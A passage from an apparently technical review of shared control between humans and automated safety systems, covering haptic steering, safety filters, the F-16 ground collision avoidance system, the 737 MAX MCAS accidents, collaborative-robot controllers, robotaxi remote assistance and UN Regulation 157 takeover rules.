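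The two rules conflict when a car is heading for the edge of its lane. The machine's share of control should rise if a drowsy driver is steering it there, but fall if the machine has a steering fault. A measure of danger alone cannot determine the right share, because that depends on whose command is causing the danger. Huang and colleagues address part of the problem by assessing the machine's command in particular. But their software relies on the car's sensors to locate the safe area, so a sensor fault could corrupt both the steering and the risk score. The method also needs a driver who is alert enough to use the extra authority.

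### Correcting the human as little as possible

A safety filter avoids having to choose a share. It checks the human's command and changes it only as far as safety requires. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built one for a racing simulator. It selects the command

$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \lVert h-u' \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(x,u') \ge \gamma V(x).$$

Here $V(x)$ is the smallest safety margin the car will have from situation $x$ onwards if it is driven as safely as possible. The margin is the distance to the track edge or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. $Q(x,u')$ is the same quantity if the car first carries out command $u'$. The factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ limits how fast the margin may shrink in one step.

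Suppose $V$ is 2 metres and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a command must preserve a margin of at least 1.8 metres. If the driver's command preserves 1.9 metres, the filter does not change it. If it preserves only 1.5 metres, the filter searches for the nearest command that preserves 1.8 metres.

This also solves the averaging problem. In the obstacle example, a driver who steers 10 degrees right has chosen a safe path, so the filter does nothing, even if a machine driving alone would have gone left. If the driver steers only 5 degrees right, the filter increases the angle to 8 degrees. A driver who wavers around straight ahead is harder to handle, because a tiny movement of the wheel could switch the correction from 8 degrees left to 8 degrees right.

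Oh and colleagues compared their minimal-correction filter with no assistance and with a last-resort filter, a form of Override that waits until $V$ reaches zero and then takes over completely. The 83 participants were split into groups of 25 to 29. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction. Drivers with the minimal-correction filter were safer and more satisfied than those without assistance, and they did not feel less in control. They also had a stronger sense of control and a smoother drive than drivers with the last-resort filter, and were at least as safe.

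The filter learned its values of $Q$ and $V$ from 12.8 million steps of simulated driving, so its protection depends on how accurate those estimates are. The simulator also did not physically move, so a correction that looks smooth on a screen might feel different in a moving car.

### Mixing rules with proven safety bounds

In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016) derive the machine's commands from a required probability of success. In their example, a wheelchair user crosses a room to the exit while a robotic vacuum cleaner moves about. They model the room as a Markov decision process, the kind of model behind ACAS X, and represent the human's strategy as a probability for each possible command in each situation.

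The method mixes these probabilities rather than the commands, since half of "up" plus half of "down" is not a useful move. Suppose the user has an 80% probability of going up and a 20% probability of going right, while the machine's figures are 10% and 90%. With equal shares, the wheelchair goes up with a probability of 45% and right with a probability of 55%. The wheelchair always makes a single move, so the commands cannot cancel out, but a user who presses "up" will sometimes go right.

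The human's share can be smaller in dangerous positions, and a safety requirement may cap it. In a small example from the same paper, a person chooses at random between a good and a bad action at each of two steps, which leads to a bad outcome 25% of the time. To reduce this to 21%, the combined strategy can choose the bad action at most about 29% of the time. The human chooses it half the time, so even if the machine never does, the human's share can be at most about 0.58.

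Five participants steered the wheelchair through a simulated room of eight by eight squares. Jansen and colleagues estimated each participant's strategy using inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a person's goals from their actions. They required at least a 0.7 probability of reaching the exit without a collision. One participant's strategy achieved 0.546, the machine's 0.906, and the blend 0.747.

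Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, improved the method so that it changes the human's strategy as little as possible:

1. The program guesses a limit on how much any action's probability may change, starting at 50 percentage points.
2. It checks whether any strategy within that limit meets the safety requirement.
3. If one does, it tries a lower limit; if none does, it tries a higher one. Each check halves the range that remains.
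4. Once the range is narrow enough, it calculates what the machine must contribute to turn the human's strategy into the one it has found.

In the wheelchair example, the largest change was 3 percentage points, compared with 15 under the older method. Small changes in many positions raised the probability of safe arrival from 0.546 to the required 0.7.

Stricter requirements leave the human less control. Cubuktepe and colleagues also simulated a drone patrol, where the largest change rose from about 5 percentage points, with a required success probability of 0.7 and an expected time limit of 80 steps, to about 60, with a probability of 0.9 and a limit of 20 steps.

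These proofs hold only if the models are right. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that 1,060 demonstrations are needed to estimate a person's probability of success to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. They also assume that the help does not change how people behave. A wheelchair user who learns that the chair avoids the vacuum cleaner may stop watching for it, and the proven bound then no longer applies. The bound of 0.7 was only for demonstration, since it allows three trips in ten to fail.

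### How well haptic steering works

Haptic steering support can help a driver avoid an obstacle that appears late. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on touch signals for drivers of automated cars, reports a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink. With 1.4 seconds to contact, drivers hit the obstacle 21.2% of the time when steering manually and 15.2% of the time with haptic support.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the machine steers towards the hazard. In a driving simulator with a force-feedback wheel, 24 people overtook slower traffic at a fixed 50 km/h while the automation helped to steer. In every automated trial, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him.

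Each participant drove four trials with haptic control and four with traded control. In the traded mode, the automation gave up the steering once the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, and began to return after the driver had stayed below that level for a second. The differences below are in standard deviations, because George and colleagues standardised their measurements:

| Measure | Haptic compared with traded control |
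|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.33 shorter |
| Highest steering torque | 0.57 lower |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.35 longer |
| Conflict between the two torques | no clear difference |

The reaction times need some caution because George and colleagues measured them differently in the two modes. They counted a reaction in haptic mode when the two torques came into conflict, and in traded mode when the driver gained authority. A driver already holding the wheel firmly might trigger a conflict before consciously responding. The time to collision does not have this problem, and it also favoured haptic control, though by a smaller margin.

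Drivers felt less understood by the car when the torques conflicted more. They disliked having the wheel resist them, but gentle guidance in the direction they intended made them feel more in control. The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and knew that the automation might fail. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

A drawback of blended control is that the driver's errors affect the steering as well as the driver's corrections. In 2020 Bhardwaj and colleagues tested emergency steering around a pedestrian in a simulator. If the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%, their results imply about 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies when it steers alone. Strong haptic guidance would lead to about 55 and weak guidance to about 228, because drivers often failed to steer correctly even when the machine did. But strong guidance is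 harder to overpower when the machine is wrong.

George's drivers had to correct the steering of a faulty machine, while most of the collisions in Bhardwaj's test happened because drivers did not follow a machine that was steering correctly. Blended control therefore looks most useful where the machine often makes mistakes that a driver can see. Override may be safer for a brief emergency that the machine handles reliably.

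There is less evidence from aviation. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, studied severe failures such as damage to an aircraft's control surfaces. They tested pilots who took over from the autopilot and pilots who supervised it, but left out continuous blending because nobody had shown that it helped in such failures.

### When the support stops

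Blended control should make a sudden loss of automation easier to handle because the driver is already steering. In a 2008 simulator study, Flemisch and colleagues switched off the automation without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been using haptic control stayed in their lane, but everyone who had left the steering to the automation ran off the road. The timing was about as bad as possible, so the result doesn't show how often a sudden loss of automation would end this way.

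People can also come to depend on the guidance. Research on motor learning has repeatedly found that physically guiding a person's movements does not help them learn and may hinder them. This is a particular concern for systems such as *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which teaches race driving with haptic control, because students must eventually drive without it. For ordinary drivers, nobody has shown whether years of haptic support would preserve steering skills better than automation that drivers only supervise.

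Drivers may also offset the added safety by driving faster. In a 2017 simulator study by Melman and colleagues, haptic support reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 cm on a narrow road, but average speed rose from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h. At the same deceleration, the higher speed increases the stopping distance by about 15%. If the support then fails, the driver has less time to respond than someone who never had it. The drivers did not speed up when the guidance gradually weakened above a set speed.

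## Override and full autonomy: the machine acts first

A fighter pilot who blacks out in a dive cannot share the steering with the machine, or approve or veto its actions. Such hazards call for Override or Full autonomy, where the machine starts the mitigation without waiting for human input.

### When there is no time to ask

A veto cannot work if the time the supervisor needs to object, $t_H$, exceeds $B - t_M$, the time budget minus the time the machine needs. The machine then has to act first, or the mitigation comes too late.

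A machine that acts first will sometimes respond to a hazard that does not exist. The mistaken mitigation is then itself a hazard, with its own time budget. Let $B_2$ be the time between the start of a mistaken mitigation and the last moment at which someone can still undo it. Override protects people from the machine's mistakes only if

$$t_R \le B_2,$$

where $t_R$ is the time a person needs to notice what the machine is doing, recognise that it is wrong and operate the control that stops it. If a car brakes hard for a plastic bag on an empty road, the driver has several seconds to cancel the braking. With a lorry ten metres behind, the driver has about a second, and the power to cancel is worth very little.

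### A separate safety controller

Engineers often use a separate safety controller to intervene. The main controller does the task, such as flying or welding, while the safety controller monitors for hazards and can override it. The safety controller has few functions, so engineers can check it more thoroughly than the main controller.

*Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) describes such a controller for a factory cell. When a monitored value changes, the controller's software loop checks whether the change matters for any hazard, issues a command if so, and updates its record of each hazard's phase. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the slowest pass through this loop in a simulated cell took about 40 milliseconds,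 which is faster than any human supervisor could respond. This slowest pass occurred when a hazard had just appeared.

Separate software does not guarantee independent failures. A safety controller that relies on one bad sensor will intervene even when the main controller or pilot is doing nothing wrong. Two aircraft systems show how much the outcome depends on the safety controller's sensors and on how much time the pilot has to undo a mistake.

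### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged F-16 into the ground because they lose consciousness under high acceleration, lose track of which way is up, or fixate on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and it has been in service since late 2014.

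The system works in the background while the pilot flies:

1. It predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data and a model of how the aircraft performs.
2. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain.
3. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5g, five times the acceleration of gravity.
4. Once the aircraft is safe, the pilot flies on.

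Deciding when the system should take over is difficult. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so an early trigger would keep interrupting pilots who were about to pull up themselves. The system therefore waits until the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have acted. A later trigger causes fewer needless recoveries but leaves a smaller margin for error.

A simplified calculation shows how late the trigger can be. An aircraft diving at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ that pulls up with a net acceleration $a$ follows a circular arc and loses a height of

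$$h = \frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos\theta).$$

At 335 m/s (about 650 knots), with a net acceleration of roughly 4g after subtracting its weight, an aircraft loses about 840 m of height pulling out of a 45-degree dive and 1,430 m pulling out of a 60-degree dive. Rolling to wings level adds to the loss. In the 45-degree dive the aircraft sinks at 237 m/s, so triggering the recovery two seconds earlier would start it almost 500 m higher, where a pilot may still be diving deliberately.

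In one recovery, a student pilot from an Arizona training squadron had blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The military aviation site Fighter Sweep reports that the system began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Just under 30 seconds passed between loss of control and full recovery, which is shorter than most such blackouts. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the pull-up and added their own input to it.

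Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the failures were independent and service conditions matched the tests, that result would put the failure rate below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. The record since then is good, though the published counts differ:

| Source | Aircraft saved | People saved |
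|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory (undated) | 11 | 12 |
| The Aviationist (April 2022) | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s | – |
| The Mobility Forum (November 2022) | 11 F-16s | 15 |
| Lockheed Martin (undated) | 12 F-16s | 13 |
| NEWSru.co.il (December 2026) | 12 F-16s | at least 13 |

The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) includes three F-22 recoveries, from 2016, 2020 and 2021, that the Air Force had not previously announced. The 15 people counted in The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) probably include the F-22 pilots. The latest figure comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a story about Israel buying the system. It matches the company's older number, so it may be out of date. Air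 Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* also estimates, without measured results, that the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths. The US Navy will install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

These counts do not include needless recoveries, which the pilot can stop with an override. If the designers rely on the pilot to stop a mistaken pull-up, the system is at Override for that hazard. The pilot tends to have time to respond, because a mistaken pull-up usually takes the aircraft away from the ground. When an unconscious pilot is heading for the ground, the recovery needs no human action, so the system is at Full autonomy for that hazard.

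### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control function behind the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, pushed the aircraft towards the ground when it activated in error. Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When the angle became too high, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose.

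MCAS, an automatic nose-down trim system on the Boeing 737 MAX, took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again if the sensor still showed a high angle. Pulling back on the control column, which stops other automatic nose-down trim on the 737, did not stop MCAS. To end the cycle, the crew had to move two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

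On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, the captain countered the nose-down commands more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The night before, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and landed safely.

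On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the crew did use the switches, about 35 seconds after the first nose-down command according to the investigators' preliminary report. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the stabiliser back with the manual wheel. The electric trim later came back on, MCAS lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accepted that MCAS had caused the nose-down commands, but criticised Ethiopia's final report because it contained too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce thrust.

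MCAS was at the Override degree, and its safety depended on $t_R$ being shorter than $B_2$. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it within about four seconds. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated the stabiliser moving by itself, but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, that failure also set off a stall warning that shook the control column and caused disagreements between the airspeed and altitude displays, so the crews had to interpret several problems at once.

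Another weakness was that the Lion Air captain could interrupt each MCAS activation, and did so many times, without removing the machine's authority to issue the next command. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser included using the cutout switches, but pilots associated that fault with continuous movement, whereas MCAS kept stopping and restarting.

Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required Boeing to change each of these features. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once per high-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes make mistaken activations rarer and give the crew more time to respond to one.

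### Deriving a safety controller from a model

Boeing's engineers chose the MCAS limits and tested their consequences afterwards. Gleirscher and colleagues reverse this order for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. They first describe the hazards and possible responses and state how much risk is acceptable, then use software to find a controller that stays within that limit.

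The model is a Markov decision process, as in ACAS X, and a policy selects one action in each state. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) builds the model in four steps for a welding cell in a British factory.

The description of the work states when each action of the operator, robot arm or spot welder is possible and what it changes. For instance, the arm can pick up the left work piece only if the arm is at the bench and its gripper is empty.

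One hazard is an operator close to the welding spot while the welder is active. In the worked example, there is a 10% chance that the operator enters the cell during operation, a 5% chance that the range finder misses the entry, and a 20% chance that a hazard not mitigated in time leads to a mishap. If these events are independent, undetected entries alone lead to a mishap on 0.1% of the occasions when the operator could enter.

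To mitigate a hazard, the controller can change the machine's activity, switch it to a more restrictive mode or use a safety function, such as a light that signals the operator to leave. In the example, an emergency stop scores 10 for disrupting production, 2 for annoying the operator and 1 for effort. Once the operator has left, the controller reverses these steps to resume.

**Searching for a policy.** A model checker, a program that examines every reachable state of a model, looks for the best policy within the limits. A typical query is

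$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{productivity}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{risk}] \le r,\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{severity}] \le s,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $r$ and $s$ are the limits that the engineer sets. Engineers can also demand that the probability of a particular mishap stay below a given value. The controller is the part of the winning policy that concerns the safety actions.

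Designers must choose the objective carefully because the policy covers the actions of the operator and the robot as well as those of the controller. Gleirscher and colleagues tried several objectives on seven versions of the cell. When they rewarded use of the safety controller, the policies avoided all mishaps in six versions. When they rewarded productivity without limiting risk, the search selected careless behavior because it got more work done, and the average probability of avoiding a mishap once a hazard was active fell to 71% in one version.

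### Results from the welding cell

Gleirscher and colleagues used their refined model to calculate the probability of reaching safety without a mishap from every state in which at least one of three hazards was active. The average was 87% without the safety controller and about 97% with it. The remaining 3% is not the cell's accident rate, because the calculation starts from states that are already dangerous. The controller did not help in the worst of these states, where the probability was 63% with or without it.

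They also compared ways of responding. The controller can stop the robot, limit its force, or adjust its speed to the distance of the nearest person:

| Operator and robot at the bench together | Operator inside the guarded area | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| limit force | stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| stop | adjust speed | 48.15 | 59 |
| limit force | adjust speed | 51.42 | 68 |
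| no controller | no controller | 64.19 | 291 |

Both scales use the model's own units, which come from scores the engineers assigned, so a risk of 0 does not mean that nobody could get hurt. The differences between rows are more informative. Limiting force at the bench instead of stopping there raises productivity by about a fifth and adds little risk. Moving from that to adjusting speed inside the guarded area raises productivity another 15% but makes the risk more than seven times as high. A designer who could only choose between stopping and carrying on would miss the second row, which looks like the best compromise.

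The next test used a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell. In 100 runs with varied timing, a simulated operator reached across the bench, walked into the cell and approached the welder. The controller detected and mitigated every hazard. Gleirscher and colleagues then simulated two operators, one at the bench and one walking to the welder. The controller protected the first but did not react to the second, who stood beside an active welder. The model allowed for only one operator, who has to leave the bench before entering the cell. Covid restrictions prevented a test on the physical cell.

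A proof about the model also does not show that the generated program does what the model prescribes. To check this, Gleirscher and Peleska derive a simpler reference version of the controller and generate tests from it. If the program has the same number of internal states and uses the same conditions as the reference, any difference in behaviour will make at least one test fail. They also plant errors in the code to check that the tests catch them. The tests can reveal programming mistakes, but not the forgotten second operator, because the reference omits it too.

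In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (2022), Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues apply the method to a robot that drives between machines. If the operator may be in its way, the robot can stop (risk 0, delay 20), slow down (risk 2, delay 13) or take a detour (risk 1, delay 15). No option is better than another on both risk and delay, so the right choice depends on the engineer's limits. Stefanakos and colleagues assumed the hazard probabilities, though they cite a project that measured similar probabilities with sensors.

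### Driverless taxis and the minimal risk condition

A factory robot can nearly always stop safely, but a driverless taxi may be in moving traffic with nobody at the wheel. At SAE Level 4, the taxi must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Depending on what has failed, it may pull over, stop in its lane or finish crossing a junction before stopping.

Remote staff can help after the car has acted, or when it cannot determine how to proceed. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) explains J3016's distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. A remote driver steers or brakes in real time, while a remote assistant only supplies information or advice and the car keeps doing all the driving. Assistance has no real-time requirement, so the car must stay safe even if the answer takes a minute or never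 comes.

Companies give their assistants different powers. At Waymo, staff can suggest waypoints for the car to follow. Staff at Argo AI, which has since closed, could only authorise actions that the car had recommended, so the decision to continue was at Consent. German law lets a "technical supervisor" approve a manoeuvre, propose another or deactivate the vehicle. In all these arrangements, the car can be at Full autonomy when a pedestrian steps into the road and at a lower degree when it has to get past a blocked lane.

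Robotaxi operators publish little about how often their cars receive remote help. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since given up its taxi service, disclosed in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. If each assistant helps one car at a time, at most about 2.3% of the fleet can receive help at once. The share could be higher among cars on the road, since some of the fleet is always parked. The figure also does not show how many requests are brief confirmations.

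### Where this arrangement has failed

Reaching a minimal risk condition can cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) underneath it. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but here the taxi should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled its fleet's software so that the cars would remain stationary in similar cases. No remote assistant could have prevented the dragging, because it was over within seconds.

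Requests for help can also come all at once. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars could treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but some asked for confirmation first. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The cars' designers considered it safe for each car to stop, but together the stopped cars blocked streets that emergency vehicles might need. The average number of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many staff an operator needs, because a single event can affect much of a fleet.

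A wrong answer from a remote assistant is more dangerous than a late one. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in Austin in January 2026 asked a remote assistant whether a school bus ahead had its warning signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the stopped bus. Under J3016, recognising and classifying objects is part of driving, which a Level 4 car must do itself. Bogdoll and colleagues had noticed that an assistant who classifies objects for the car does not fit this definition, although several companies planned to use assistants this way. Safety around the school bus depended on a person giving the right answer during the event, so by the first of the six questions, the car's handling of that hazard was not at Full autonomy.

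## Handing control over while a hazard is developing

The degree of shared control can change during an event. A car at Full autonomy may reach roadworks it cannot handle and signal the driver to take the wheel, or a driver who dislikes what the car is doing may grab the wheel unprompted. The change takes time, which leaves less time for the mitigation.

Designers have to decide who may start a change of control, what triggers it, how each side confirms it, and what happens if the human does not respond. If confirmation fails, the human and the machine may steer against each other, or neither may steer. Pilots guard against this with a spoken exchange in which one hands over the controls, the other accepts them, and the first confirms. A car has to infer from the driver's hands and eyes whether the driver has taken over.

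### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies in detail a handover for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat does something else (SAE Level 3). The original version, in force from January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. In January 2023 the limit rose to 130 km/h for systems that can change lanes by themselves during an automatic stop, and stayed at 60 km/h for the rest.

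The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The car must issue one as soon as it detects a failure or an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver does not take over. The driver can also trigger a demand by unbuckling the seat belt, leaving the seat for more than a second, or pressing the brake or accelerator.

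| Time after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, turns off films and games on its built-in screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | escalates the demand and adds a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | begins a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², in its lane or towards a safer place |
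| At standstill | switches the system off and stays put until someone drives it away |

Suppose the car keeps its speed $v$ for the ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². Between the demand and standstill it travels

$$10v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}.$$

At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), this distance is 524 m and takes 19 seconds to cover, so the car has to issue the demand at least that far before the motorway ends. At 60 km/h, it is about 200 m and takes 14 seconds.

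The driver does not always get ten seconds. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself, even if it has already asked the driver to take over.

The car's takeover request is a Warning. If the driver doesn't respond, control of the hazard moves to Full autonomy and the car stops itself. The countdown resembles a Veto, but it gives the driver time to take control rather than to object to the stop.

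### How the car confirms a takeover

The driver can take over by turning the wheel with enough force, or by braking or accelerating while holding it. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task. Braking without a hand on the wheel slows the car but does not switch the system off, because that would leave nobody steering.

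The car can also resist a takeover. It may delay switching off automated control until an imminent collision risk has passed, and may weaken or suppress driver input that would cause a collision.

Between transition demands, the car must keep checking that the driver is available to respond. It needs at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, from the last 30 seconds. Without them it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who faints just after passing the check could therefore be unconscious for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, even if it does so at the earliest permitted moment, 10 seconds after the demand. At 130 km/h the car covers about 2 km in that time, so the arrangement is safe only if the car can deal with whatever it meets on the way.

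### The rules as of December 2026

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists four supplements to the 2023 version, the last from June 2025. Their descriptions cover topics such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, but don't mention the handover times. According to the Council of the European Union, the UN's vehicle forum was due to amend Regulation 157 in June 2026, so it is worth manufacturers checking the times above against the latest consolidated text.

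*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the forum also approved broader rules for fully autonomous driving systems at the same session, including a draft Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

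The new rules separate features that need a "fallback user", who must take over on request, from features that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the system must check that this user is ready before transferring control, and must bring the car to a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody responds. Draft guidance from the UK, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would also allow a feature to hand the driving over to its fallback user when a police officer or other road safety agent gives the car an instruction.

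According to drafting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, the new rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars on the road, and a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe). A manufacturer whose system relies on a fallback user will need evidence that the person can take over in the time allowed, and experiments on drivers are directly relevant to this.

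### How long drivers need

In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues analysed 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Drivers were slower if they had been using a handheld device. They were faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the takeover request included a sound or vibration.

The three-second average is a poor basis for a design, even though it is well below the UN's ten seconds. In the same analysis, takeover times varied more between drivers where the average was longer, and a designer has to allow for slow drivers. Takeover time also depends partly on how the experiment is set up, because people given less time respond sooner. Most of the studies timed the first action, such as touching the wheel or the brake, which does not show whether the driver understood the situation.

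Drivers who take over quickly may still drive less well at first. Zeeb and colleagues (2016) found that drivers who had been reading or watching a video got their hands back on the wheel as quickly as others, but then strayed 8 to 9 cm further from the lane centre. In a simulator study by Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018), most distracted drivers switched off the automation within seven or eight seconds, but took about 12 to 15 seconds to look at both a mirror and the speedometer. Merat and colleagues (2014) reported that steering took 35 to 40 seconds to become stable.

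A later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) covered 51 experiments and examined the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. Takeovers were worse when drivers had been doing something else, especially something that used the same senses or hands as driving. The evidence that a shorter time budget impairs takeovers was weak, and the displays tested as aids made no clear difference. Keeping drivers from becoming deeply absorbed in other activities may therefore help more than giving them extra time.

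These findings mean that a driver who passes the attention test by looking up and gripping the wheel after four seconds may not know about the lorry alongside until much later. Regulation 157 makes the handover somewhat less abrupt. After the system switches off, the car may keep helping with the steering and gradually reduce that help, so control is blended for a short time. Emergency braking also stays on.

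### Gleirscher's takeover model

Gleirscher modelled a planned handover in a German-language volume edited by Beyerer and Winzer, *Beiträge zu einer Systemtheorie Sicherheit* (2018). A car is about to leave the roads where automated driving is permitted. The model divides the trip into three driving situations, and for each of four types of collision it records who must prevent it and how severe it could be, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very severe):

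| Collision with | Severity in all three situations | Automated driving permitted | About to leave the permitted area | Automated driving not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle in front | 4–5 | machine | both | driver |
| vehicle behind | 3–5 | machine | both | driver |
| edge of the road | 2–5 | machine | both | driver |
| vehicle alongside | 2–4 | machine | both | driver |

Responsibility here means the task of preventing the collision, not legal liability, from which some countries give the user immunity while the system is driving. The task passes from the machine to the machine and driver together, and then to the driver alone, but the severity of the possible collision stays the same. A handover therefore changes only how likely a crash is, depending on how well the new party does the job.

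"Both" is the least clear entry because two parties who must each prevent a collision may each leave it to the other. Regulation 157 resolves this by requiring the car to keep driving until the driver has demonstrably taken over. In the meantime, the driver must get ready and respond.

Gleirscher then lists what can go wrong on the way and scores how much each factor raises the risk, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (strong). The scores are provisional estimates, not measurements. A script for his analysis tool YAP assigns a response to most of the factors:

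| Factor | Response in the script | Permitted area | About to leave | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The route will soon leave the permitted area | check that the driver is alert | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The driver has not taken the wheel | visual signal | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Still not, after a second attempt | sound | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Still not, after a third attempt | seat vibration | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| The driver shows no intention of taking over | drive to a safe place and shut down | 1 | 4 | 5 |
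| The car finds no safe path to a stopping place | none named | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The second row shows that having no hands on the wheel is harmless while the car is allowed to drive itself but dangerous a few hundred metres later. In the last row, the driver has not accepted control and the machine cannot finish its own mitigation because there is nowhere to stop, so the search for a stopping place should begin before the first request to take over.

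The script includes no times, and its first request would not satisfy Regulation 157, which requires a sound or vibration as well as a visual signal from the start. The model is useful for listing the combinations a designer has to provide for.

Gleirscher also defines when a system in a hazardous state is still acceptable. It is $(l, p, e)$-safe if it can reach a state with a risk below $l$, with a probability of success above $p$, and at a cost below $e$. An invented example shows what this means for handovers. Suppose 90% of drivers take over well, 7% do not respond, and 3% take over but then make a serious mistake. If the automatic stop works 99% of the time, the probability of reaching a safe state is

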